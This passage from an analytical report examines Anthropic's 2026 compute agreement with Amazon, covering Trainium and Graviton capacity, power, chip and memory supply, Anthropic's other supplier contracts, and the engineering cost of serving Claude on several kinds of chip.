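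Training agents multiplies this work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. For a programming task, each attempt needs its own copy of the code and a sandbox to run it in, and the score may depend on whether the tests pass. A training step with 1,000 tasks and 16 attempts at each needs 16,000 sandboxes, or 64,000 cores at four cores per sandbox. If Anthropic has too few cores, attempts wait in a queue, and expensive accelerators may sit idle until the scores arrive.

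Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues described Anthropic in 2025 as the most aggressive AI lab in expanding reinforcement learning, so it probably needs a large number of CPUs for that work. Amazon has also linked the future development of its Graviton CPUs to the "agentic AI era". But Graviton uses the Arm instruction set, so software available only for Intel-type processors has to be translated or run on a different machine.

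A Graviton4 processor has 96 cores and a Graviton5 has 192. "Tens of millions" means at least 20 million:

| Cores | Graviton4 processors | Graviton5 processors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 208,000 | 104,000 |
| 50 million | 521,000 | 260,000 |
| 90 million | 938,000 | 469,000 |

Twenty million cores could run 5 million four-core sandboxes at once. Assuming 5 watts per core, including memory and the rest of the server, the cores would draw 100 MW, or 2% of 5 GW.

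Some of the cores may not be for sandboxes, because every Trainium server also needs CPUs to manage its accelerators and feed them data. Trainium2 servers use Intel processors for this, but the liquid-cooled Trainium3 system has one Graviton4 for every four Trainium3 chips, according to Patel and colleagues. If all 5 GW used that design, its 3.4 million Trainium3 chips would come with about 855,000 Graviton4 processors, or 82 million cores. Amazon's "tens of millions" of cores could therefore be largely inside the Trainium servers, in separate machines for agents and data, or in both.

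## How much capacity has arrived, and what limits the rest?

As of 5 December 2026, neither Anthropic nor Amazon appears to have published how much of the new capacity is running. Nearly 1 GW was due by the end of the year under the April schedule. AWS's installation rate suggests that Amazon could meet that deadline, but only by giving Anthropic most of the Trainium chips it has installed since the deal.

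### The first gigawatt

Amazon's quarterly reports reveal little about how much capacity has arrived. In its second-quarter results, Amazon (2026) mentioned "multi-year, multi-gigawatt commitments" from Anthropic and OpenAI, but these are orders rather than running capacity. Epoch AI's satellite-based estimate for New Carlisle dates from March, before the deal, so it doesn't include any capacity added since.

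Anthropic's total capacity from all its suppliers sets a loose upper limit on how much came from Amazon. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about reporting by The Information, puts that total at 1.4 GW in 2025 and 5 GW in 2026. The increase of 3.6 GW is easily large enough to include nearly 1 GW from Amazon, but it also includes capacity from Google, Microsoft and others. The 2026 figure was partly a forecast, since Parekh wrote in mid-October. He also describes Anthropic as pressing its partners to open data centres sooner, so it was evidently still short of computing power six months after the deal.

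AWS's installation rate allows a better check. On Amazon's October earnings call, Andy Jassy said AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). That is about 6,200 a day, or 2.25 million a year, including Nvidia's chips as well as Amazon's. At a constant pace, AWS would install about 1.57 million accelerators between 20 April and the end of December. Nearly 1 GW corresponds to roughly 800,000 Trainium chips, about half that number.

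Amazon hasn't said how many of the recent chips are Trainium. In its first-quarter results, Amazon (2026) said it had received more than 2.1 million AI chips over the previous 12 months, more than half of them Trainium. If half of the accelerators installed since April were Trainium, Anthropic would need nearly all of those Trainium chips. If three-quarters were, it would need about two-thirds of them. Anthropic would need fewer chips, about 720,000, if a Trainium3 draws 1,000 watts instead of 700. AWS may also have sped up since September.

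Anthropic plausibly received such a large share in 2026. Most Trainium chips in AWS data centres serve a handful of large customers and Bedrock, according to Voltgrid News' *Amazon Reportedly Tests Trainium Outside AWS, Sales From Late 2027* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The other very large customer, OpenAI, doesn't start expanding its Trainium capacity until 2027.

AWS's revenue is also consistent with a large delivery, but it is weak evidence. Revenue rose from $37.6 billion in the first quarter to $46.0 billion in the third. By SemiAnalysis's figures, half a gigawatt of Trainium3 costs its owner about $0.8 billion a quarter, so Anthropic's new capacity could account for a small part of that growth and be hard to detect in the total.

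There is no direct public confirmation that Claude runs on Trainium3 in regular service. Amazon said in February that the chip was handling production workloads (work for real users, not tests) but didn't name the customers. Anthropic's engineers had shown working Trainium3 kernels two months earlier, and the April schedule included Trainium3 capacity for Anthropic later in the year. Some of Claude's traffic therefore probably runs on the chip now, though nobody outside the companies can say how much.

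### How fast AWS is building

Amazon expects capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Most of the money goes to AWS and AI, but the total also covers robots and satellites.

The quarterly figures below come from three accounts of Amazon's earnings calls: MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) and, for the third quarter, 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026). The backlog is future revenue that customers have committed to in contracts with AWS. A dash marks a figure left out here.

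| Quarter of 2026 | AWS revenue | Amazon's capital spending | AWS backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $37.6 billion | $43.2 billion | – |
| Second | $42.2 billion | $53.1 billion | $496 billion |
| Third | $46.0 billion | $75.9 billion | $578 billion |

Amazon spent $172.2 billion in the first nine months, which leaves about $48 billion for the fourth quarter if its $220 billion estimate for the year holds. That would be a sharp drop from the third quarter. Amazon may have bought some equipment early, or it may exceed its estimate. Jassy expects Amazon to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027.

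The backlog equals about three years of AWS revenue at the current rate. If it includes Anthropic's whole $110 billion minimum, Anthropic accounts for roughly a fifth of it.

Spending has grown much faster than the number of chips. Amazon received 2.1 million chips in the year before its first-quarter results, an average of one every 15 seconds, compared with one installed every 14 seconds in the third quarter. Newer chips cost more, but they are also more powerful, so computing power has grown faster than the number of chips. Amazon also pays for buildings long before it can fill them, and higher prices account for part of the increase in spending.

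At the present pace, the full 5 GW is years away. It would take about 3.4 million Trainium3 chips at 700 watts each, and AWS takes a year and a half to install that much capacity for all its customers combined. If three-quarters of AWS's accelerators were Trainium and Anthropic got two-thirds of those, delivery would take three years. If both shares were one-half, it would take six. A higher-powered Trainium4 would reduce the number of chips needed, but not the power or the buildings.

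Amazon also has to keep raising money. Its operations produced $168.3 billion in cash in the 12 months to September, but capital spending exceeded that by $42.4 billion, according to third-quarter results from Amazon (2026). The company raised $67 billion of long-term debt in the first half of 2026, up from less than $1 billion a year earlier. Jassy told investors that Amazon could afford the programme, and there is no sign so far that a lack of money has slowed construction.

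### Electric power

Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?* quotes Jassy as saying in late 2025 that AWS had doubled its power capacity since 2022, had added more than 3.8 GW in the previous 12 months and would double that capacity again by 2027.

If AWS's capacity doubled between 2022 and late 2025, half of the total was added in that period. AWS added at least 3.8 GW in the last year of it alone, so it had at least 7.6 GW in late 2025. Doubling again by the end of 2027 would mean adding at least another 7.6 GW. In July 2026 Jassy said this expansion was on schedule.

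Nearly 1 GW for Anthropic in 2026 is therefore at most about a quarter of what AWS has to add in an average year. The full 5 GW will be harder to supply. With OpenAI's 2 GW, it comes to 7 GW, close to the minimum AWS is adding for all its customers in two years. Amazon doesn't have to supply all 7 GW by 2027, but it will have to keep expanding quickly after that.

To connect a large campus to the grid, a utility may need to build power lines, substations and sometimes new power plants, which can take longer than building the data centre. Some developers avoid the wait by generating power on site. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned on-site gas generation in the United States, and estimates that renewables will supply less than 20% of the energy from on-site projects by 2032.

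Generators are scarce too. Anthropic took over orders for 1.7 GW of Caterpillar gas generators from a Texas company, OnePWR, in a $3.4 billion deal, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*. Taking over existing orders let Anthropic avoid a six-year wait, according to the Tom's Hardware headline *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*. The price is $2 billion per gigawatt, a small addition to the $30 billion or more that a gigawatt of data centre costs. Amazon arranges the power for its own sites, so these generators are probably for Anthropic's other data centres, but both companies are buying in the same tight market.

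Amazon's accounts contain another sign of rising power costs. Its finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, reported a second-quarter gain of about $600 million on contracts that secure electricity for current and future operations, mostly at AWS. A fixed-price contract becomes more valuable to the buyer when market prices rise, so electricity probably now costs more than Amazon agreed to pay.

### Buildings

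Jassy said in July that Amazon starts spending on a data centre about two years before it can install servers. A data centre that Amazon started because of the April 2026 deal would therefore open around spring 2028. Anthropic's first gigawatt has to go into data centres that were already under way when the companies signed, which is probably why they could promise a figure for 2026 but gave no dates for the rest.

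Construction can be faster. At New Carlisle, the first seven buildings started up about 16 months after land clearing began. But Amazon had been looking for a site since early 2023, and a new campus needs permits and a utility willing to supply it. AWS has planned its capital spending for the next eight to ten quarters, into late 2028 or early 2029, and Jassy said he could see demand for gigawatt-scale deals into 2029.

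Amazon could get space sooner by renting from neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI computers. Jassy said this lowers a cloud company's operating margin by about 35 percentage points compared with leasing data centres long-term. AWS owns most of its capacity or holds it on long leases, which keeps costs down but leaves fewer ways to make up the shortfall when a building is late.

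### Water, land and electricity bills

New Carlisle, the largest known site serving Anthropic, almost certainly takes its power from the grid, because a utility's subsidiary suggested the land. Disputes there have centred on the wetland, the pumped groundwater and the neighbours' dry wells. Amazon says its data centres worldwide are more than seven times as water-efficient as the industry average, and that it is three-quarters of the way to its 2030 goal of returning more water than its data centres use. These figures cover the water used to run data centres, but the neighbours were complaining about construction. Pumping out groundwater to keep trenches dry can lower the water table even if the site uses little water for cooling.

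The state's case for the campus rests largely on the size of Amazon's investment. A large customer can also help other electricity users by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. Opponents of data centres usually answer that utilities must build new plants and lines to supply these sites, and that households may pay part of the cost through their bills. Whether a particular site raises or lowers other customers' bills depends on the rates the regulator sets, and on who pays for the new equipment if the data centre uses less power than planned.

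Using grid power can also lead to new fossil-fuel plants. Better Data Center Project attributes much of the 200 GW of fossil generation now being built for the grid to data centres. It estimates that Anthropic's computing across all suppliers could emit 32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2028. Amazon's share would depend on how much capacity it has delivered by then and on which power plants supply each site.

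### Chips from TSMC

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Trainium3 with its 3-nanometre process, one of its most advanced, and other chip designers compete for the same production lines. Voltgrid News reports that supply from these lines is the main constraint on Trainium. It also cites a Bloomberg report in which Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's chip business, describes how hard it is to secure enough supply for the next Trainium chip.

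Amazon's statements also point to a shortage. In February it expected customers to commit to nearly all of its Trainium3 supply by the middle of the year, and by the first-quarter call they had reserved almost all of it. The reserved chips have not necessarily been delivered, but a customer who wants many more at short notice will have trouble getting them.

Including Trainium2 in the April deal eases this problem a little, because TSMC makes those chips with its older 5-nanometre process and they don't use up 3-nanometre production. Voltgrid News reports that Amazon is also considering a second manufacturer for later Graviton processors. If Amazon moves some Graviton orders elsewhere, it could ask TSMC to use the freed production for Trainium, but this would come too late to add much to supply in 2026 or 2027.

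### Memory

Each Trainium3 chip needs 144 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so the 3.4 million chips that 5 GW could run would need about 490 million gigabytes. Using Trainium2 instead would only reduce that to about 460 million gigabytes, because each chip has less memory but the same power could run 4.8 million of them.

Rising memory prices have already made AWS's expansion more expensive. In July, Amazon raised its 2026 spending estimate from about $200 billion to $220 billion, and Jassy attributed the increase to the cost of memory. Much of that $20 billion therefore pays for higher prices and adds no capacity. Jassy was referring to memory in general, and Amazon hasn't said how much of the increase comes from high-bandwidth memory.

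Higher prices for parts don't necessarily delay deliveries, since Amazon can pay them. Jassy said prices in signed contracts hold for the full term, while new contracts reflect current costs. If Anthropic's contract works this way, Amazon bears the higher cost of the capacity it promised in April.

In 2026, chips and memory look like tighter limits than electricity. AWS says its power expansion is on schedule, while customers have reserved nearly all of its Trainium3 supply and AWS is adding accelerators at barely changed rates. Electricity may become the tighter limit in the following years, because Amazon buys servers only a few months before it uses them but has to start building a data centre two years ahead and secure power for it.

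### Who else wants the chips

OpenAI is Anthropic's largest known rival for Trainium. By the time Amazon reported its first-quarter results, OpenAI had committed to use about 2 GW of Trainium capacity through AWS starting in 2027, or two-fifths of Anthropic's maximum. OpenAI's demand will start to grow just as Anthropic expects to receive most of its own capacity.

Customers had committed more than $225 billion to Trainium by the first-quarter call. By July, customers had reserved most of AWS's capacity for 2027 and a good deal of it for 2028. Anthropic signed early enough to be among them. The companies haven't disclosed whether Anthropic would have priority over OpenAI in a chip shortage, or whether Amazon would spread the shortage across all its customers.

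Bedrock also needs accelerators. The number of tokens it processes rose nearly 17-fold in a year, and Amazon has added models from OpenAI, Moonshot AI, SpaceXAI and Z.ai. Bedrock sells Claude as well, so its growth takes Trainium capacity away from Anthropic's business only when the chips run other companies' models.

The other named users, including Uber, Pinterest and start-ups such as Poolside, Odyssey and NEURA Robotics, are much smaller. According to Bloomberg's report, Amazon offers discounts and incentives to attract companies like these. The chip is nearly sold out, but having more customers would make Amazon less dependent on two AI labs that are both developing their own chips.

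Graviton is also in demand. Jassy wrote in his April letter to shareholders that two large customers had asked to buy all of AWS's Graviton capacity for 2026. Amazon refused because other customers needed it. Anthropic's tens of millions of cores have to come from the same supply.

Amazon also plans to sell Trainium to customers who will run it in their own data centres. In July Jassy said only that the company was exploring the idea, but by October he intended to start in late 2027. Bloomberg reported on 29 November that Amazon was already testing Trainium in data centres that AWS did not build, and checking that it works with other companies' network equipment. Amazon has confirmed the 2027 date but has not named a buyer or a price.

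How these sales affect Anthropic depends on what is scarce in late 2027. If AWS runs short of buildings or power, selling chips to companies that have their own buildings and power takes nothing away from Anthropic. If TSMC's production or memory supply is still the limit, every Trainium chip Amazon sells elsewhere is one it can't install for Anthropic.

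## Is Trainium now the main platform for Claude?

Trainium was probably Claude's main platform at the end of 2025, but probably isn't any more. Anthropic has since added Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs faster than it has added Trainium. Trainium should supply around two-fifths of Anthropic's computing power by the end of 2026. Anthropic is probably already spending more on Nvidia GPUs than on Trainium.

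### What "primary" means

In April 2026 Anthropic called AWS its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads". AWS also rents out Nvidia GPUs, so it could be the primary provider even if little of Anthropic's work ran on Trainium. In practice a lot of it does, since Anthropic was already using more than a million Trainium2 chips. But Anthropic didn't define "mission-critical", so it could run most of its experiments or overflow traffic elsewhere without contradicting that statement.

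The statement is also more than seven months old. Since then, Anthropic has signed contracts with SpaceXAI (a subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX), AMD, Nscale and Lambda, and has expanded its contract with Google.

Counting chips is a poor way to identify the main platform because accelerators differ so much in computing power. AMD's newest rack has 72 GPUs with a combined 8-bit performance of up to 1.4 exaflops, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). That is about 19 petaflops per GPU, compared with 1.3 for a Trainium2, so about 67,000 of these GPUs would match a million Trainium2 chips. Power and spending are better measures, although computation per watt and per dollar also varies between chips. Training and inference need separate answers because a chip can do most of one and little of the other.

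### Who supplies Anthropic's computing

The terms for Amazon, Google and Microsoft come from Sean's account of the S-1 as amended on 2 November. The 10 November amendment left the Google and Amazon minimums unchanged, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The table's figure for the cloud company Akamai is also from Cape Fear Advisors. The SpaceXAI terms come from Zinner, and the Nscale figures from Kobie (2026), in *Reports*. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) lists the conditions on the AMD, Nscale and Lambda deals. A dash marks an omitted term.

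| Supplier | Chips | Power | Money | Period | Ways out and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium | Up to 5 GW | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Uncured material breach only |
| Google | TPU | About 6 GW | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Uncured material breach only |
| Google and others | TPU | – | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery 2028 to 2031 | Depends on delivery and deployment |
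| Broadcom | Probably TPU | Probably within Google's 6 GW | Up to $125.2 billion in rent | Five years | – |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | About 1 GW | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Breach, or capacity not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | – | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| AMD | AMD MI450 | Up to 2 GW | – | From first half of 2027 | Pricing, financing and capacity terms |
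| Nscale | Nvidia | 0.46 GW | $45 billion | Six years | Nscale has to seek financing |
| Lambda | Nvidia | – | At least $34.9 billion | – | Lambda needs a lease on its building |
| Akamai | – | – | About $11.6 billion | Seven years | – |

Google's 6 GW is inferred by subtracting Amazon's 5 GW from the 11 GW that Parekh attributes to the two companies together. At least two agreements contribute to it. TechInformed reported that Google agreed in October 2025 to supply up to a million TPUs, with "well over a gigawatt" coming online in 2026. Two weeks before the Amazon deal, Anthropic (2026) announced multiple gigawatts of TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom, starting in 2027.

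The Broadcom row is also partly inferred. Forlini gives $125.2 billion as the rent on five-year leases under Anthropic Direct, a programme in which partners build and run data centres for Anthropic alone. Broadcom's equipment leases also run for five years, so most or all of that rent probably goes to Broadcom.

The rows don't add up to a meaningful total. Some are minimums, some are maximums, and Anthropic has further contracts for buildings and power.

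### Amazon's share of the contracts

Amazon's $110.0 billion is about 12% of the $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases that Anthropic reported on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that "substantially all" of that total is for compute and infrastructure. The next amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026), but Amazon's share is still about 12%.

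Amazon's share is almost three times as large when measured by power. Parekh cites The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* for a count of at least 14.8 GW of deals since October 2025. He lists 11 GW from Amazon and Google as the largest part of that count, so it includes the April deal, and Amazon's 5 GW is about a third of the total.

The two shares differ mainly because $110.0 billion is a minimum and 5 GW is a maximum. Based on SemiAnalysis's estimate for Trainium3, building up steadily to 5 GW by the end of 2030 would cost Amazon about $245 billion over the contract. If Anthropic paid that much, Amazon's share of the total commitments would be 24%, much closer to a third.

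Some other suppliers also charge more for the same power. Nscale's contract works out to about $16 billion per gigawatt per year, while Trainium3 costs its owner about $6.3 billion. Amazon will charge more than that to make a profit, but probably less than Nscale. The dollar total also includes buildings and power for up to 20 years, and deals that Anthropic signed after The Information made its count in September.

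Both shares may be a little high. Sean reports that Anthropic's table of obligations excludes the $125–150 billion of later TPU capacity. If the $895.4 billion total also excludes it, adding it would lower Amazon's share of the money to just below 11%.

The 14.8 GW probably leaves out most of SpaceXAI's capacity. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and AMD account for about 14 GW, and Nscale's 0.46 GW and a 0.4 GW lease with the data-centre company TeraWulf bring the total to about 14.9 GW. SpaceXAI's bill of about $37 billion a year at full delivery would pay for 2.3 GW at Nscale's price. Including that would reduce Amazon's share of the power to about 29%.

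Better Data Center Project could identify specific sites for only 5.9 to 9.6 GW of the roughly 15 GW contracted. Shares of contracted power are therefore a better guide to what Anthropic may use around 2030 than to what it uses today.

### What Anthropic uses now

Parekh cites reporting by The Information that puts Anthropic's total capacity at 1.4 GW in 2025 and 5 GW in 2026. Anthropic's first million Trainium2 chips, most or all of them in place by the end of 2025, need 0.8 to 1.0 GW. That is 57–71% of the 2025 total, so Trainium probably provided most of Anthropic's computing power then.

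If Amazon delivers nearly 1 GW more by the end of 2026, Trainium will reach 1.8 to 2.0 GW, or 36–40% of the new total. Of the remaining capacity, about 3 GW, more than 1 GW should be TPUs and up to 2 GW would be other chips, mostly Nvidia GPUs. Trainium may therefore still be the largest of the three, but Nvidia could match it. These figures combine estimates and forecasts that may measure power at different points, so it's unclear which will be ahead.

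If a Bloomberg report is right, about half of Anthropic's computing budget in the third quarter of 2026 went to Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion that quarter, including $5.0 billion for short-term commitments. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Bloomberg has reported that Anthropic is the unnamed "Customer B" that brought SpaceX $5.03 billion of revenue in the same quarter. Neither company's filing connects the $5.0 billion to the $5.03 billion, but the figures match closely.

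Amazon, Google and the other suppliers would then have shared the remaining $4.9 billion. At SemiAnalysis's estimate of $1.05 an hour for a Trainium3, a million chips would cost $2.3 billion a quarter, or just under 25% of the total bill. Anthropic's actual spending on Trainium could be lower, because Trainium2 is an older and probably cheaper chip, or higher, because Amazon charges more than its own costs and Anthropic has added chips since April.

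SpaceXAI's share of the spending is larger than its share of the computing. Anthropic told investors that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. It plans to replace short-term compute with long-term capacity as it becomes available. If Anthropic ends the SpaceXAI agreements, which it can do from early 2027, Trainium's share of the budget will probably rise. But large amounts of TPU and AMD capacity are also due in 2027, so Trainium won't necessarily regain its lead.

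### Which work runs on which chips

Chen and Patel reported in October 2026 that Anthropic runs production inference and reinforcement-learning rollouts on Trainium2 and Trainium3. Anthropic and Amazon have not directly confirmed that Claude serves users on Trainium3.

A rollout is one attempt at a task during reinforcement learning. Rollouts are part of training, but computationally they are inference, because most of the work is generating tokens one at a time. They can therefore use much of the software Anthropic has already tuned for serving Claude on Trainium.

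A developer can also run the rollouts on one kind of chip and the parameter updates on another, so rollouts on Trainium don't prove that the rest of the training happens there. The developer does have to copy the updated parameters to the rollout chips regularly. For a model with a trillion parameters, each copy is 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter.

Amazon's Andy Jassy said in February 2026 that Anthropic was training its next model on Trainium, which is separate evidence that Trainium is used for other kinds of training. But developing a model also takes many smaller experiments, which can run on different chips, and Trainium used to fall short in experimental work.

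This weakness matters because research uses more computing than serving customers does. Most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Even if Trainium handled every request to Claude, it could still do less than a third of Anthropic's computing, measured by cost.

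Anthropic uses TPUs, like Trainium, to both train and serve Claude. It was already doing so when it signed the October 2025 deal, and it planned to train future models on the new TPUs. SpaceX's S-1, quoted in Willison (2026), describes Anthropic's first agreement as access to the Colossus and Colossus II data centres, without specifying what Anthropic would run there.

The case for Trainium as Claude's main platform is therefore strongest for inference and rollouts. No published figure gives Trainium's share of either, or of the training runs that produced recent Claude models.

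### Running one model on several kinds of chip

To move Claude from a Trainium server to a TPU, Anthropic's engineers need fast kernels for each chip, and they have to divide the model differently because the chips have different amounts of memory. A model with 1.1 trillion parameters, at one byte each, needs at least eight Trainium3 chips, four Nvidia B300s or three AMD MI450s. Each way of dividing the model creates a different pattern of communication between chips.

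Even correct programs can give slightly different results on different chips, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. For example, the numbers that the 16-bit BF16 format can represent just above 256 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But if a chip adds the two ones first, it gets 258. Accelerators usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes the differences much smaller but doesn't remove them.

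A small difference can change an answer when two tokens are almost equally likely. One chip may produce "large" and another "big", and the rest of the text then differs too. Both answers may be equally good, so engineers can't test a new chip by checking for identical words. They have to compare the quality of many answers, and a fault that affects only a few of them is easy to miss.

Rounding also complicates reinforcement learning across different types of chips. The parameter update uses the probability the model gave to each token in a rollout. If Trainium generated the token and another chip recalculates its probability slightly differently, the update contains an error. Engineers can correct for the difference or make the two calculations match more closely.

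*A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published in September 2025, describes how such problems reach users. Three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September.

One fault, which had little to do with the type of chip, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. A routine load-balancing change increased the number of misrouted requests, which reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour.

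Another came from a wrong setting on Anthropic's TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some users who wrote in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

The remaining fault shows most clearly how hardware can affect a model's output. Claude's software calculated token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but Google's compiler for TPUs converted some steps to 32 bits to make them faster. The most likely token sometimes differed between the two sets of results, and the best token could drop out of consideration. Anthropic had a workaround, but removing it in August exposed a separate bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. The method returned wrong results only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic replaced the method with an exact one that was slightly slower.

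None of the three faults was specific to Trainium. But Anthropic was serving Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs at the time, and the faults affected different platforms at different rates. Users' complaints therefore didn't point to a single cause, and Anthropic's usual evaluations hadn't detected the problem.

Every additional kind of chip makes testing harder. Suppose Anthropic serves four models in two configurations each. With three kinds of chip, it must check 24 combinations whenever it changes its software, and a fourth kind raises that to 32. AMD's MI450 will add to this work in 2027.

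Anthropic also needs software to decide where each job runs. Forlini reports that the S-1 describes a "proprietary orchestration layer" that assigns work to Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs across several clouds. It took years of significant investment to build.

The engineering cost is still small compared with the computing bill. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic spends about $39 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. If supporting several chips took 300 engineers at $1 million each, both invented figures, a 0.8% saving on computing would cover the $300 million cost. Even with several times as many engineers, a saving of a few per cent would be enough. Mistakes and delays are probably a more serious problem than the expense, since a subtle fault can worsen Claude's answers for weeks.

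### What Anthropic gains from using several

The clearest benefit of not relying on Trainium alone is supply. Anthropic signed its first agreement with SpaceX in May 2026, and the capacity began arriving in May and June. Anthropic could use SpaceX's spare Nvidia GPUs almost immediately because it already had software for them. If Claude had run only on Trainium, Anthropic would have had to wait for Amazon, however much it was willing to pay. AWS needs about two years from starting a data centre to installing servers.

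Using several kinds of chips also protects Anthropic if one design is late or performs worse than expected. If Trainium4 were six months late, Anthropic could send more work to TPUs or AMD's GPUs, provided it had enough of them. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic, Meta and other large AI companies buy from more than one chip supplier because of supply bottlenecks.

Being able to switch chips helps Anthropic negotiate prices only on purchases above the minimums it has already promised. It owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion in total. At SemiAnalysis's estimated costs, the minimum owed to Amazon pays for only about 2 GW over the decade. Unless the contract already fixes the price of the remaining 3 GW, Amazon will have to compete with Google for that business. But Anthropic can credibly threaten to leave only if Claude already runs well on Google's TPUs.

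Anthropic Direct preserves some of this freedom, because Anthropic can secure a building early and compare the chips on sale when the building is nearly ready. To keep that choice open, its engineers have to maintain software for several kinds of chip, including some that Anthropic may not buy.

AMD is helping to reduce that cost for its own GPUs. It plans to use Claude to speed up work on ROCm, the software programmers use to run models on those GPUs. It will also invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

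The nine suppliers are not independent sources of chips, though. TSMC manufactures advanced accelerators for Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and all these chips need high-bandwidth memory. A shortage at TSMC or among the memory makers would affect every supplier in the table at once. Several of the newer suppliers also depend on lenders. The November amendment to the S-1 warns that providers may delay, reduce or reprice promised capacity if financing becomes unavailable or more expensive.

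## What do the two companies gain and risk?

The deal gives Anthropic capacity it could hardly buy at short notice, and gives Amazon a customer large enough to justify designing its own accelerators. In return, Anthropic has promised ten years of minimum payments. Amazon is building data centres for a company in which it holds a stake worth more than twice those payments.

### What Anthropic gets

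*Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026) reported in October that customers had already booked AWS capacity for the rest of 2026 and most of 2027. By then, a company looking for a large block of capacity was too late, but Anthropic had signed in April.

A shortage can be expensive. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but it would have made a small profit if its $5.0 billion of short-term compute had cost 12% less.

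Going without the capacity would probably have cost Anthropic more than committing to it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and took in $16.28 billion in revenue, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). That is about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar spent on that computing. Additional capacity may earn less per dollar, but Anthropic can pay a high price for it and still make money on it.

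Trainium's lower cost matters more as the price of AI falls. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If Jassy's figure of 30% better price-performance holds for Anthropic, spending $11 billion a year on Trainium would buy computing that would cost $14.3 billion on comparable GPUs. Whether Anthropic saves that $3.3 billion depends on its contract price, and Google's TPU may offer a similar saving. 鲍 reports that, according to Amazon, customers of Trainium and Graviton together saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter, but that is the seller's figure and includes ordinary CPU work.

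Anthropic's influence on chip design is harder to value. Trainium3's emphasis on 8-bit arithmetic suits Anthropic better than it suits most developers. But OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, will also have access to the chip and benefit from improvements that Anthropic's engineers suggested.

### What Amazon gets

Anthropic trains and serves a leading model on Trainium, which gives other buyers good evidence that the chip can handle demanding work. Commitments to Trainium and Graviton have grown more than 20-fold in a year, according to 鲍. But much of that growth may come from very few customers. If the $225 billion of Trainium commitments that Amazon had counted by its first-quarter call includes Anthropic's minimum, Anthropic accounts for almost half of the total. A shortage of accelerators also pushes buyers towards any chip they can get.

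The contract also reduces Amazon's risk in building data centres. AWS starts paying for a data centre about two years before it can install servers, and a minimum commitment reduces the chance that the building opens without a customer. AWS made $17.8 billion of operating income on $46.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter, according to Amazon. At that margin of 39%, the minimum would bring in about $4.3 billion of operating income in an average year. The real figure is probably lower, because large AI customers negotiate discounts and their hardware is expensive.

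Trainium also makes Amazon less dependent on Nvidia. At SemiAnalysis's estimated costs, a million Trainium3 chips cost their owner about $9.2 billion a year, and a million of Nvidia's GB300s cost about $20.2 billion. The two performed about equally per chip in the AgentX test. For every million GB300s that Trainium3 can replace, Amazon and its customers therefore save about $11 billion a year between them. Amazon can also negotiate better terms with Nvidia if it can credibly threaten to buy less.

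Amazon's main risk as a builder is the capacity Anthropic's minimum spending doesn't cover. If Amazon builds all 5 GW and Anthropic spends only the minimum, which pays for an estimated 2 GW, Amazon has to find other tenants for the rest. That would be easy today. D'Innocenzio quotes Jassy as saying customers are "gobbling it up" almost as fast as AWS installs it. Finding tenants would be much harder if demand for AI fell generally, because they would be cutting back at the same time as Anthropic.

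### Can Anthropic pay if its customers leave?

Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers are much larger than its customers' commitments to Anthropic. About $13.1 billion of its first-half revenue, or 80%, came from businesses that pay according to use, Kahn reports, and many contracts let the customer cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic wrote in the S-1 that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, but it also expects its growth rate to decline.

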